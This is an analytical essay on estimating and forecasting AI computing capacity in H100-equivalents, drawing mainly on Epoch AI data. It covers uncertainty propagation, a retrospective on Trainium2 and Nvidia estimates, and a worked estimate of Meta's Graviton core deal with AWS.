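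Published schedules are better than an assumed build-up. Meta's accounts list non-cancelable commitments of $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year in 2029 and 2030. These include much besides cloud computing, so they give only an upper limit on its cloud commitments. Companies sometimes give a target for the first year. When Anthropic signed for several more gigawatts from Amazon in April 2026, the target was to have 1 gigawatt of Trainium online that year, according to Epoch AI.

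A customer can also take over chips that are already running. When Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026, it didn't have to wait for construction. But the deal didn't increase the number of chips running worldwide, and SpaceX's own AI laboratory lost the use of those chips.

Counting an option to expand requires further assumptions about how likely the customer is to use it and when. If the new chips then take nine months to go from order to use, an option the customer hasn't used by April adds no running chips that year. For later dates, an option on 100,000 GPUs with a 30% chance of use adds 30,000 to the mean and nothing to the median. The mean is the right figure for a total over many companies. For one company, it is clearer to give two scenarios, one where the customer uses the option and one where it doesn't, because an all-or-nothing option adds either 100,000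 GPUs or none.

### Retirement and failure

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, and it doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. This matters little while capacity is growing fast. In a fleet that doubles every nine months, chips more than three years old provide only 2^(−36/9), or 6%, of the capacity. If the fleet doubled every two years, they would provide 35%.

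Nvidia's sales show how quickly a chip generation's share of computing power can fall. In older data from Epoch AI, Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, provided 86% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in early 2023 and 21% by late 2024. Most of this decline happened because new Hopper chips were added, not because A100s were scrapped.

Retirement reduces a chip count by a larger percentage than it reduces a total in H100e, because the old chips are weaker. It also matters for long contracts such as Meta's agreement with CoreWeave, which could outlast the chips that serve it in the first year. CPU fleets probably grow more slowly than AI fleets, so a larger share of their chips is near retirement.

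Chip failures require a smaller correction when the fleet is young. In a fleet that doubles every nine months, the average chip is about 13 months old. If we assume that 5% of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, the fleet would be about 5% smaller.

### Forecasting ahead

There are two main ways to forecast a fleet: extending its past growth and adding up announced projects. The first uses the same two quantities as the share running:

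**chips running *h* months from now = chips sold to date × 2^((*h* − *L*)/*D*)**

If the total sold was 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and doubles every nine months, about 50 million would be sold by the end of 2026. With a three-month lag between sale and operation, 40 million of those would be running by then.

The forecast depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the growth rate. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. Using 3.3 instead of 2.5 raises the forecast of chips sold by about a third after one year and by about three-quarters after two. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

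The growth of the world's supply limits how fast a single company can expand. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace it would reach 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027, while its internal forecast was in the "low double-digit" range. Epoch AI gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity. If they quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of the total within five years. Long before then, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could expand.

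Adding up announced projects avoids having to choose a growth rate, and it shows where and when capacity should appear. But it misses projects that nobody has announced, and it can count the same chips several times if the chip maker, the cloud company and the customer each announce them. Coverage also improves slowly as a list grows. The list in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gained ten sites between September and early December 2026, but its coverage of global AI computing rose by only two percentage points.

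Extrapolating the trend and counting planned projects can give very different estimates. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Extending that trend from Colossus 2's 1.11 million H100e in June 2026 gives about 3.6 million in June 2027. But Cottier also reviewed planned sites and found none that would be far ahead of Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, and Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 itself to reach only about 1.8 million by early 2027. For a single site over the next year, the project list is more reliable, because a site of that size takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. For a company with many small sites, or for dates more than about two years away, the trend is usually more reliable.

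### The AI 2027 forecast and Meta's 2024 plan

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, published in April 2025. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicted that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean assumed that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and production would grow 1.65-fold, for a combined growth of about 2.25-fold. The supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production.

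Dean's forecast for 2025 was close, falling between later estimates of about 20 million H100e sold and 16 million running. It was accurate partly because it started too high and then grew too slowly, and these errors offset each other. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025 implies fewer than 7 million.

The figures for individual companies were less accurate. The table adds the forecast gains for 2025 to the fleets Dean assumed for the end of 2024.

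| Owner | Forecast for end of 2025, million H100e | Later estimate, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Meta | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 1.5 | 0.55 |

For xAI, Dean used an announced plan to spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. SpaceX's fleet reached 1.4 million H100e only by mid-2026. The later estimate for xAI counts only running chips, so some of the missing hardware may not yet have been installed at the end of 2025.

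Dean's forecast of 40 million chips for 2026 matches the extrapolated number of running chips and is about a fifth below the number sold. Dean wrote of chips "available", which could mean running or sold. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that it expects growth in training compute to slow.

Meta's plan from January 2024 is harder to assess. Besides buying 340,000 Hoppers that year, the company aimed to have the equivalent of 600,000 by year-end, but never confirmed that it did. Epoch AI estimates that Meta then owned 603,000 H100e in Nvidia GPUs, or 829,000 including its AMD chips. It estimates that about 562,000 of that total were running, with a 90% interval of 368,000 to 778,000. Meta therefore probably owned 600,000, but the chance that it had that many running is close to even. Its AI laboratory could use only about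 248,000.

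## Combining the uncertainties and testing the range

The estimator now has a range for each factor in the conversion and must combine them into one range for the result. If a company says it has bought "hundreds of thousands" of accelerators but doesn't name the chip, the estimator gives the count a log-uniform distribution and allows for any chip from a Trainium2 to a GPU in a GB200 system. For the share of chips running, the estimator uses Epoch AI's interval for Google's chips at the end of 2025.

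| Factor | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 217,000 | 447,000 | 923,000 |
| H100e per chip | 0.66 | 1.29 | 2.5 |
| Share running | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The middle values multiply to about 400,000 H100e. Multiplying the three low ends and then the three high ends gives a range of 79,000 to 2 million, which is much too wide for a 90% interval. Each factor has only a 5% chance of falling below its low end, so if the errors are independent, all three will do so about once in 8,000 cases. The range therefore covers about 99% of the probability.

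### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling solves this by simulating the errors. A computer carries out four steps:

1. Draw a random value for each factor from its distribution.
2. Multiply the values and record the result.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the results and read off the median and the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5%.

In most draws, a high value for one factor meets a middling or low value for another, so extreme products are rare.

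*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses this method to estimate AMD's sales. Each draw picks values for AMD's revenue from AI chips, the mix of models and the price of each model, then divides revenue by price. The method can also handle cases that don't fit a simple formula, such as the one-in-four chance that Meta was renting no computing capacity at the end of 2025.

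The exact shape of each distribution usually matters less than its width. When Epoch AI replaced the flat price distributions for AMD and the normal ones for TPUs with lognormal ones, the medians and intervals hardly changed.

### The shortcut for lognormal factors

When the factors only multiply, a pocket calculator is enough. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and when independent errors add, their squared spreads add too. The log spread of a factor is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm:

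**log spread = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**, for a lognormal factor with a 90% interval

**log spread = ln(*b* ÷ *a*) ÷ 3.46**, for a log-uniform factor with limits *a* and *b*

For the example, this gives:

- Number of chips: ln(1,000,000 ÷ 200,000) ÷ 3.46 ≈ 0.46
- H100e per chip: ln(2.5 ÷ 0.66) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.41
- Share running: ln(0.87 ÷ 0.55) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.14

The combined spread is √(0.46² + 0.41² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.63. A 90% interval extends 1.645 spreads to each side, so the estimator divides and multiplies the median by e^(1.645 × 0.63), or about 2.8. The median is 400,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 140,000 to 1.1 million. This method treats the uncertainty from the wording as bell-shaped when it is flat, but an exact calculation moves each end of the interval by less than 1%.

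The mean is the median times e^(*s*²/2), where *s* is the combined spread. Here it is about 490,000. The mean is better than the median for adding up many companies.

Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind provides a test of the shortcut. Its inputs are the fleet Google owned (4.25 to 5.85 million H100e), the share of it that was running (55% to 88%) and DeepMind's share of the running capacity (32% to 67%). The shortcut gives 0.99 to 2.52 million H100e, close to the 1.01 to 2.55 million from Epoch AI's full simulation. Multiplying all the lows together and all the highs together would give 0.75 to 3.4 million.

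### What to research next

The squared spreads also show how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. In the example they are 0.21 for the wording, 0.17 for the chip generation and 0.02 for the lag, which are over half, about two fifths and about a twentieth of the total. The table shows how much the interval would narrow if the estimator knew one factor exactly.

| What the estimator finds out | Combined log spread | Top of interval divided by bottom |
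|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.63 | 8.1 |
| The exact share running | 0.62 | 7.7 |
| The exact chip | 0.48 | 4.9 |
| The exact number of chips | 0.43 | 4.2 |

Spending a week researching installation times would barely improve this estimate. The number of chips affects it most, but companies disclose which chips they use more often than how many, so it is probably best to start by identifying the chip generation.

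### Errors that move together

The shortcut assumes that the errors are independent. If two factors tend to be wrong together, the formula needs another term:

***s*² = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂**

The correlation ρ runs from −1 to 1. In the example, the correlation between chip generation and the share of chips running may well be negative, because a company with the newest chips has probably had less time to install them. If ρ is −0.5, the interval shrinks slightly, to about 150,000–1.05 million.

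Ignoring a positive correlation is more dangerous because it makes an estimate look too precise. Someone who overrates DeepMind's importance within Google would probably guess too high on both its share of the cloud half and its share of the internal half, so Epoch AI's model draws the two shares with a correlation of 50%. The resulting interval for DeepMind's overall share is 35 percentage points wide, compared with about 29 if the draws were independent.

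One wrong price assumption can also distort many estimates at once. In January 2026, Epoch AI's data table split Nvidia's Blackwell sales into eight rows by quarter and model, with a 90% interval for each. The medians add up to 2.54 million. If the errors in the rows were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would have an interval of about 2.39 to 2.71 million. But the rows rely on closely related price assumptions, and a price that is too high in one quarter is probably too high in the next. If all the errors move together, adding up the lows and the highs separately is the right method, and it gives an interval of 2.17 to 2.97 million, which is two and a half times as wide.

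The same problem affects agreement between sources. If several analysts all started from one leaked price or one company plan, their agreement adds little.

### Hard limits

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so some draws can be impossible. In the example, about one draw in 250 has more than 100% of the chips running. The estimator can discard such draws and sample again, or clip them, which means moving them to the limit. Epoch AI clips several of its inputs, including the AI laboratory's share of Meta's computing capacity, which it keeps between 10% and 90%. Clipping piles up probability at the limit, but this does little harm if few draws cross it.

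Total supply also limits the estimate. Epoch AI puts total sales of Google's TPUv7 through early November 2025 at about 80,000, so a statement from that month about "hundreds of thousands" of TPUs could not have referred only to TPUv7s. This rules out the highest capacity per chip. An estimate for a whole fleet can be compared with the world's stock, which Epoch AI put at just over 15 million H100e at the start of 2026. The top of the example's range would have been about 7% of that, a plausible share for one of the largest buyers but not for a startup.

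Chip production limits future computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates how many logic wafers and how much advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory the world's suppliers can deliver each quarter. A forecast that needs more than this is too high, whatever the company announced.

Dividing the dollar figure by the number of chips catches cruder mistakes. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports $100 billion of revenue from "four billion" Hopper GPUs, or $25 each, but the correct number was 4 million.

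### When two methods disagree

If two independent estimates of the same quantity have log spreads *s*₁ and *s*₂, the gap between them has a log spread of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²). The uncertainties in the estimates can explain a gap of up to about twice that size.

For OpenAI at the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated 384,000 H100e from electrical power (90% interval 276,000–485,000) and 506,000 from cloud spending (297,000–773,000). On a log scale, these intervals imply standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.29, so the difference between the estimates should have a standard deviation of 0.34 if their errors are independent. The actual difference is ln(506 ÷ 384) ≈ 0.28. Two sound methods with these uncertainties would differ by at least this much about four times in ten.

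In such a case, the estimator can average the two estimates on the log scale, weighting each by 1 ÷ *s*². The power estimate gets about three times the weight of the other estimate, and the average is about 410,000. Epoch AI instead uses the power estimate alone, but the choice makes little difference.

If the gap is several times larger than expected, at least one method contains a mistake, and averaging the results would hide it. The estimator should check whether both methods use the same date and units, and whether one counts chips owned while the other counts chips used. If the estimator finds no explanation, the final range should cover both results. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips shows what can happen otherwise.

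### The Trainium2 estimate

Epoch AI released its chip sales data on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Amazon didn't publish Trainium2 sales, so You and colleagues started from two of the Project Rainier sites, estimating 1 million chips in New Carlisle, Indiana, and about 300,000 in Canton, Mississippi. They assumed that these 1.3 million were about half of all Trainium2 chips, which gave a total of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Epoch AI wrote in its data table that it was "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million.

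On February 5, Amazon (2026) reported "1.4 million chips landed". Chief executive Andy Jassy said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI's estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8, and in March Epoch AI cut it to 1.4 million.

Both the site count and the presumed share seem to have been wrong. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites had about 714,000 and 320,000 chips at the end of 2025, or 1.03 million together. That is 74% of Amazon's total rather than the presumed half. On a log scale, the share accounts for about 60% of the error and the site count for the rest.

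Some of the evidence had already pointed to a higher share. In October 2025, Amazon said that its Trainium2 business had grown by 150% in one quarter, just as Project Rainier was starting up, which means that new business made up 60% of the total. You and colleagues inferred from this that the two sites held more than half of the chips in Amazon's cloud, but still used a share of about half for the whole stock. They may have given too much weight to an estimate that Amazon had deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, many of them older models.

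The site count relied partly on a planned figure. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reports that Jassy said Anthropic expected to reach 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. You et al. took Amazon's figure as support for their count at New Carlisle alone, then added the chips at Canton. If Jassy meant all the chips Anthropic was using, they counted some of them twice.

Amazon's figures for Project Rainier leave some doubt about this explanation. The company gave "nearly 500,000" chips in October and "500,000+" in February. If the February figure was current and covered every site, the project had only a little over a third of the total, and the site count caused the whole error. But Amazon may have repeated an old figure.

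Earlier evidence had suggested that the estimate of 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips might be too high. Morgan Stanley had forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million would be made in 2025, and SemiAnalysis' data implied that about a fifth of all production so far dated from 2024. Together these suggest a total of 1.4 to 1.75 million, entirely below the estimate. You et al. concluded that the bank's forecast looked too low. A range covering both methods would have run from 1.4 to 3 million and just included Amazon's figure.

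### What "landed" may mean

Part of the gap could come from the word "landed", which might mean delivered or running. Amazon also called the chips "fully subscribed", which suggests customers were using them. But in its report on the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) said it had "landed" more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months and described other chips as "to be deployed", which makes "delivered" the more likely meaning.

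The difference is too small to make the estimate correct. Epoch AI now thinks that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025. If "landed" meant running and chips took a quarter to install, Amazon would have had about 325,000 more waiting to be installed, for a total of about 1.7 million. The figure may also describe February 5 rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests that these two problems together could cause an error of perhaps 10%.

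Epoch AI has since rebuilt the Project Rainier calculation with a range for each input. It assumes the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. The result is 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. This interval contains Amazon's figure, but Epoch AI already knew it when setting the ranges.

### Nvidia's disclosures

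The Nvidia revenue model did better. The table compares the model's estimates through October 2025, and the first Trainium2 estimate, with what the companies disclosed. The Nvidia ranges assume that all quarterly errors move together.

| Chips | Estimate | Range | Disclosed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.3 million | 3.6–5.1 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.54 million | 2.2–3.0 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
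| Amazon Trainium2 | 2.5 million | 2–3 million | Over 1.4 million | Almost 80% too high |

The Hopper result is a weak test because Epoch AI had adjusted its prices to fit. The Blackwell count is just above the unrounded top of the range, 2.97 million. If the quarterly errors were independent, the miss would be more than four spreads, which is practically impossible by chance. Rounding could explain part of the miss, since Nvidia's "6 million" dies might have been as few as 5.5 million, or 2.75 million packages, but that is still more than the model's 2.54 million.

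Epoch AI suggests the model may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The extra 300,000 Hoppers, at about $29,000 each, represent roughly $9 billion. At $39,000 per Blackwell, that revenue would account for about 230,000 more Blackwells, half of the shortfall. The model may also have set Blackwell prices too high, since it treats every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, although some buyers chose cheaper versions.

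### How wide the intervals should be

Epoch AI says it is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Trainium estimates. That ranking was right, but the Trainium2 range was far too narrow. A 90% interval around 2.5 million with 1.4 million at the bottom would need a top of about 4.5 million.

A range of nearly a factor of two in each direction is a sensible starting point for an estimate that depends on a guessed share. For a large supplier that publishes its revenue, a factor of 1.2 in each direction may be enough if the estimator treats price errors as shared.

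Three cases are very little evidence for either rule. Even if an estimator's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, at least one of three independent cases will fall outside its interval 27% of the time. An estimator whose intervals contain the truth only half the time will get all three right one time in eight. It would take a few dozen cases to distinguish intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time from ones that contain it 70% of the time. The available cases also aren't a random sample, since Nvidia and Amazon chose to publish these totals, presumably because they were impressive.

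### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. What does the number count? Packages, dies, cores and H100e can differ by large factors, and the chips a company owns may not be the ones it uses.
2. Which date does it describe, and were the chips ordered, delivered or running by then?
3. Which inputs did a company disclose, and which did the estimator guess? A plan belongs with the guesses until the company confirms that it carried it out.
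4. How much does the answer change if the weakest guess is wrong? With 1.3 million chips at the Project Rainier sites, raising their share from 50% to 90% cuts the Trainium2 total from 2.6 to 1.4 million.
5. Does the range have a stated probability? A "plausible range" could mean 50% or 99%.
6. How did the estimator combine the ranges? Multiplying all the lows and all the highs usually makes the result too wide, and treating a shared price as several independent ones makes it too narrow.
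7. Do the price per chip, the power per chip and the share of world supply look reasonable?
8. Does a second method give a similar answer from different inputs? If it doesn't, look for an explanation and not just a decision to ignore one of them.
9. Did the estimate come out before the disclosure that it matches? If not, the estimator may have adjusted the inputs to fit.
10. Does the estimator publish corrections? Epoch AI's changelog records both the Trainium2 cut and the change in Nvidia prices, so readers can see which of its results are real tests.

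## Worked example: Meta's Graviton processors at AWS

Amazon announced its agreement with Meta on April 24, 2026, and gave one quantity, saying that the deployment "starts with tens of millions of Graviton cores", with room to expand. Journalists soon added a chip count, a minimum length for the agreement and its rough value. Having both a core count and a chip count narrows the range of possible totals, but an estimator first has to check where each figure comes from.

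### Where each figure comes from

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Inks Deal to Use Amazon’s Graviton Processors for AI* (2026) described a multibillion-dollar deal to rent "hundreds of thousands" of chips. It cited Nafea Bshara, an Amazon vice president, as saying that Meta was getting access to Graviton processors under a multiyear deal, but it gave no source for the number of chips. Quartz, citing CNBC, reported that the deal would last at least three years. The Next Web's *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal for Amazon Graviton5 chips* reported that most of the capacity would be in US data centers and that Meta had previously used Graviton only on a small scale.

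| Fact | Earliest source found |
|---|---|
| Tens of millions of cores to start, with room to expand | Amazon |
| Hundreds of thousands of chips | Bloomberg Law, with no named source |
| A value in billions of dollars | Bloomberg Law, with no named source |
| Rental, not purchase | Bloomberg Law |
| At least three years | CNBC, according to Quartz |
| Mostly in the United States | The Next Web |

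The core count is the best supported of these. Amazon repeated it in its first-quarter results, and chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that Meta "has committed to using tens of millions of Graviton cores" (Amazon (2026)). The word "committed" also means that Meta has more than an option to use that many cores.

The chip generation is less certain. The Next Web described the cores as Graviton5, while Amazon wrote only that Graviton5 is "purpose-built for these workloads". The Next Web also quoted Bshara saying that Meta chose Graviton5 "for price performance", so most of the cores are probably Graviton5. But Graviton5 was still only in preview at AWS in April, so Meta may have started on Graviton4.

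The chip count may have been derived from the core count. At 192 cores per chip, 20 million cores would fill 104,000 Graviton5 chips and 99.9 million would fill 520,000, so anyone who converted Amazon's core count to chips would get something like "hundreds of thousands". In that case the chip count adds no information. Alternatively, the chip count could cover the whole contract, while Amazon's core count covers only the start of it. The calculations below assume that both counts describe the same hardware and that somebody at Amazon gave the chip count separately.

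### The Quartz correction

Quartz first reported hundreds of thousands of processors, which matches Bloomberg's figure. It then published a correction saying Meta had agreed to deploy "tens of millions of AWS Graviton processors, not hundreds of thousands". Whoever wrote the correction had apparently noticed that Amazon's number was larger but missed that it counted cores. The corrected article still has "tens of millions of Graviton cores" in its second paragraph.

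Twenty million Graviton5 processors would have 3.8 billion cores, so the correction inflates the deal 192-fold. Wccftech made the same mistake when it wrote that Meta would add "Tens of Millions" of Graviton CPUs and remarked that this was a huge number given the 192 cores in each.

A price check shows the error in the corrected article. At AWS's list price, 20 million of these processors would cost about $1.6 trillion a year, nearly nine times AWS's entire revenue. Without that check, an estimator could easily trust the article over Bloomberg's report, because corrections usually make an article more reliable.

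### Intersecting the two counts

With Graviton5 chips and strict readings, the calculation has three steps:

- Hundreds of thousands of chips: 200,000 to 999,999 × 192 = 38.4 to 192 million cores
- Tens of millions of cores: 20 to 99.9 million
- Both together: 38.4 to 99.9 million cores, or 200,000 to 520,000 chips

The chip count sets the bottom of this range and the core count sets the top. The top is now 2.6 times the bottom, compared with five times for either phrase alone.

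Graviton4 has half as many cores per chip, so the chip count now sets the upper bound and the core count sets the lower bound. A million chips would have only 96 million cores, and the lower bound is 20 million cores. The table also covers an order with equal numbers of both chips, which averages 144 cores per chip. The loose readings start at 100,000 chips and 10 million cores.

| Chips | Reading | Cores | Number of chips |
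|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton5 | Strict | 38–100 million | 200,000–520,000 |
| Half Graviton5, half Graviton4 | Strict | 29–100 million | 200,000–694,000 |
| Graviton4 | Strict | 20–96 million | 208,000–999,999 |
| Graviton5 | Loose | 19–100 million | 100,000–520,000 |
| Half Graviton5, half Graviton4 | Loose | 14–100 million | 100,000–694,000 |
| Graviton4 | Loose | 10–96 million | 104,000–999,999 |

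The upper estimate barely changes from row to row, but the lower estimate falls to slightly more than a quarter of its highest value. Whether the deal could be as small as 20 million cores depends on the chip generation and on how carefully someone chose the words "hundreds of thousands".

### Cores and vCPUs

AWS rents out each Graviton core as one vCPU, so 38 to 100 million cores provide the same number of vCPUs. The same number of cores could provide twice as many vCPUs on processors with two threads per core, which Meta also uses. Roach (2026), in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*, reported in September that agents from Meta's Muse run on an AMD chip with 128 cores and 256 threads. Matching 38.4 million Graviton5 cores would take 300,000 of those chips, which would provide 77 million vCPUs if a cloud provider rented them out by the thread.

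Roach's article also allows a rough check on demand. Each agent gets two cores and 8 GB of memory, about the same as AWS's m9g.large instance, so 38.4 million cores could run about 19 million agents at once. The Next Web puts Meta's audience at three billion people a day, so about one in 160 of them would need to have an agent running at the same moment to fill the cores. That's high for 2026 but not absurd for a contract of three years or more, and Amazon says the chips will also do other work at Meta.

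### What the cores would cost at list price

The m9g.48xlarge, which uses a whole Graviton5 chip, costs $9.393 an hour in Ohio, Northern Virginia and Oregon, according to RunsOn's *m9g EC2 instance family*. Prices in the other regions run from $9.98 in Malaysia to $12.13 in Tokyo. The bare-metal version costs the same, which matters because Amazon mentions bare-metal instances as a way for Meta to run its own virtual machines. The yearly price per core is:

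$9.393 × 8,760 ÷ 192 ≈ $429

At that price, 38.4 million cores would cost $16.5 billion a year, and 100 million would cost $43 billion. Over three years, the 38.4 million cores would cost $49 billion. A reporter who knew a contract was worth that much would hardly call it "multibillion-dollar". If the phrase means less than $10 billion, at least one input to the calculation must be wrong.

The table shows the discount needed to close the gap over a three-year contract, both for a deployment that starts at full size and for one that grows evenly.

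| Cores | Build-up | Three years at list price | Discount for a $10 billion total | Discount for a $30 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | None | $26 billion | 61% | None |
| 20 million | 18 months | $19 billion | 48% | None |
| 38.4 million | None | $49 billion | 80% | 39% |
| 38.4 million | 18 months | $37 billion | 73% | 19% |
| 38.4 million | 3 years | $25 billion | 59% | None |
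| 100 million | None | $129 billion | 92% | 77% |

AWS sometimes rents out these machines far below list price, selling spare capacity at "spot" prices on the condition that it can take the machine back at short notice. In the fall of 2026, the spot price of an m9g.48xlarge was 69% below list in Oregon and 86% below in Ohio. But Meta presumably wants machines that it can keep, and AWS had little reason to discount them so heavily when other customers were asking for the same chips. At an 80% discount, AWS would collect about $49,000 per chip over three years, which has to cover the chip, its share of the server, 768 GiB of memory and the power. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026) reports that higher prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for the year. Jassy said on the same earnings call that servers and networking equipment break even in less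 than three years. A discount of 50–70% seems more consistent with these figures than one of 80%.

A slow ramp can't by itself explain the gap. Even if the build-up took the entire three years, AWS would still have to cut its price by 59% to bring the total down to $10 billion. A contract longer than three years would widen the gap.

A lower core count is one possible explanation. Twenty million cores would roughly halve the bill, but they would fill only 104,000 Graviton5 chips. Either the chips would have to include older models with fewer cores each, or "hundreds of thousands" would have to be a loose description. Instances with less memory would also cost less per core without changing the core count.

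**A total in the tens of billions of dollars** is possible, but Jassy's remarks to investors are evidence against it. "Multibillion" has no firm upper limit, and Meta does sign contracts of that size. The Next Web puts its commitments to CoreWeave at $35 billion and to Nebius at $27 billion. But Jassy told investors about $225 billion of revenue commitments for Trainium, and in the same remarks he described Meta's deal only in cores. If the deal had been worth $40 billion, he would have had a good reason to mention it.

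No single explanation has to be extreme. With 38.4 million cores, an 18-month build-up and a 60% discount, the contract would be worth about $15 billion. With the same build-up and discount, 100 million cores would bring it to $39 billion. The price check therefore makes the lower half of the range more likely but doesn't rule out the upper half. Narrowing the core count further with this check would require a reported contract value.

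### What AWS could supply

Amazon publishes far less about Graviton than about its AI chips. Jassy said on the October earnings call that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, in Chinese), which works out to about 2.25 million a year. Amazon has given neither a comparable rate nor a fleet size for Graviton.

The best clue is in Jassy's April shareholder letter. Two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 Graviton capacity, and AWS refused because other customers needed it (Amazon (2026)). Meta may have been one of the two. Either way, Meta can't be getting all of that capacity, and the total must have been small enough for one company to consider using all of it.

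Revenue gives a rough estimate of the Graviton fleet's size. According to the letter, Amazon's chips business, which covers Graviton, Trainium and the Nitro networking cards, brings in more than $20 billion a year. Suppose Graviton accounted for half of that, and customers paid on average half the list price of Graviton4, or about $197 per core-year. Customers would then be paying for about 50 million cores. If Graviton's share were a quarter or three-quarters, the result would be 25 or 76 million. Both the revenue share and the average price are guesses, but they suggest that Meta's order is about as large as all the Graviton capacity AWS was renting out before it. Amazon called Meta "one of the largest Graviton customers in the world", which would be an understatement if the order were near 100 million cores.

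Later figures fit an order of that relative size. CRN reports that revenue commitments for Graviton nearly tripled in the second quarter, the one in which Amazon announced the deal. If Meta accounted for most of the increase, its contract was worth up to twice all the earlier Graviton commitments combined. (CRN also reports that Graviton5 had reached 98% of AWS's thousand largest customers. Jassy had given that figure in April for Graviton as a whole, so it says nothing about how far the new chip had spread.)

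Electrical power is unlikely to limit the deployment. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025, and even 100 million cores would need only a small fraction of that. Chip production is a more likely bottleneck, because Graviton5 and Trainium3 both use a 3-nanometer process and may compete for the same factory capacity.

### News of the rollout

AWS made Graviton5 generally available on June 10, six months after the preview began. In its update announcing the release, Amazon (2025) wrote that Meta was "signing on to deploy" tens of millions of cores, which was still a plan. In September, AWS extended Graviton5 to instances with more memory (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Graviton5-powered R9g cloud instances*). AWS was therefore selling some of the new chips to customers other than Meta.

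Jassy said in July that AWS would be short of capacity in 2026 and 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* reports that growing demand from AI agents had made even Amazon's own underused instances valuable. The low spot prices are surprising given this shortage, but AWS may keep some machines free for sudden peaks in demand and rent them out cheaply in the meantime.

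Revenue from Amazon's chips business is a weak test of how many cores Meta was using by the end of June. Amazon (2026) reported that the business's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in the second quarter, about $5 billion more than in the first. If Meta paid 30% of the list price, 38.4 million cores would have added $4.9 billion, or nearly all of the increase. Trainium was also growing quickly, so most of Meta's cores were probably not yet generating revenue.

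On October 29, Amazon (2026) listed Meta among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since July, but gave no details. Meta could have taken up its option to expand, or bought something unrelated to Graviton. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) expect Amazon to begin selling its Trainium chips outside AWS in 2027 and see a strong case for selling Graviton the same way. Such sales could also compete for supply and slow the later part of Meta's deployment, but would not delay the cores due in 2026.

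### The estimate

To combine the evidence, the estimator can give each reading of the deal a probability and spread it log-uniformly over the matching range:

| Reading | Cores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Graviton5, strict | 38–100 million | 65% |
| Equal numbers of Graviton5 and Graviton4, strict | 29–100 million | 20% |
| Graviton4, strict | 20–96 million | 5% |
| Graviton5, with 100,000–200,000 chips | 19–38 million | 10% |

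The price check then makes large totals less likely. A simple way to account for this is to halve the weight each time the number of cores doubles. The probabilities and the size of this adjustment are judgments, and another estimator could reasonably choose differently.

The result is a median of 47 million cores, with a 90% interval of 22 to 90 million. This is almost the same as the estimate from Amazon's wording alone (a median of 45 million and an interval of 22 to 92 million), because the reported chip count raises the estimate and the price check lowers it again. Both were still useful, because the wording alone gave no reason to trust the middle of the range over a figure such as 25 million, and no basis for a chip count.

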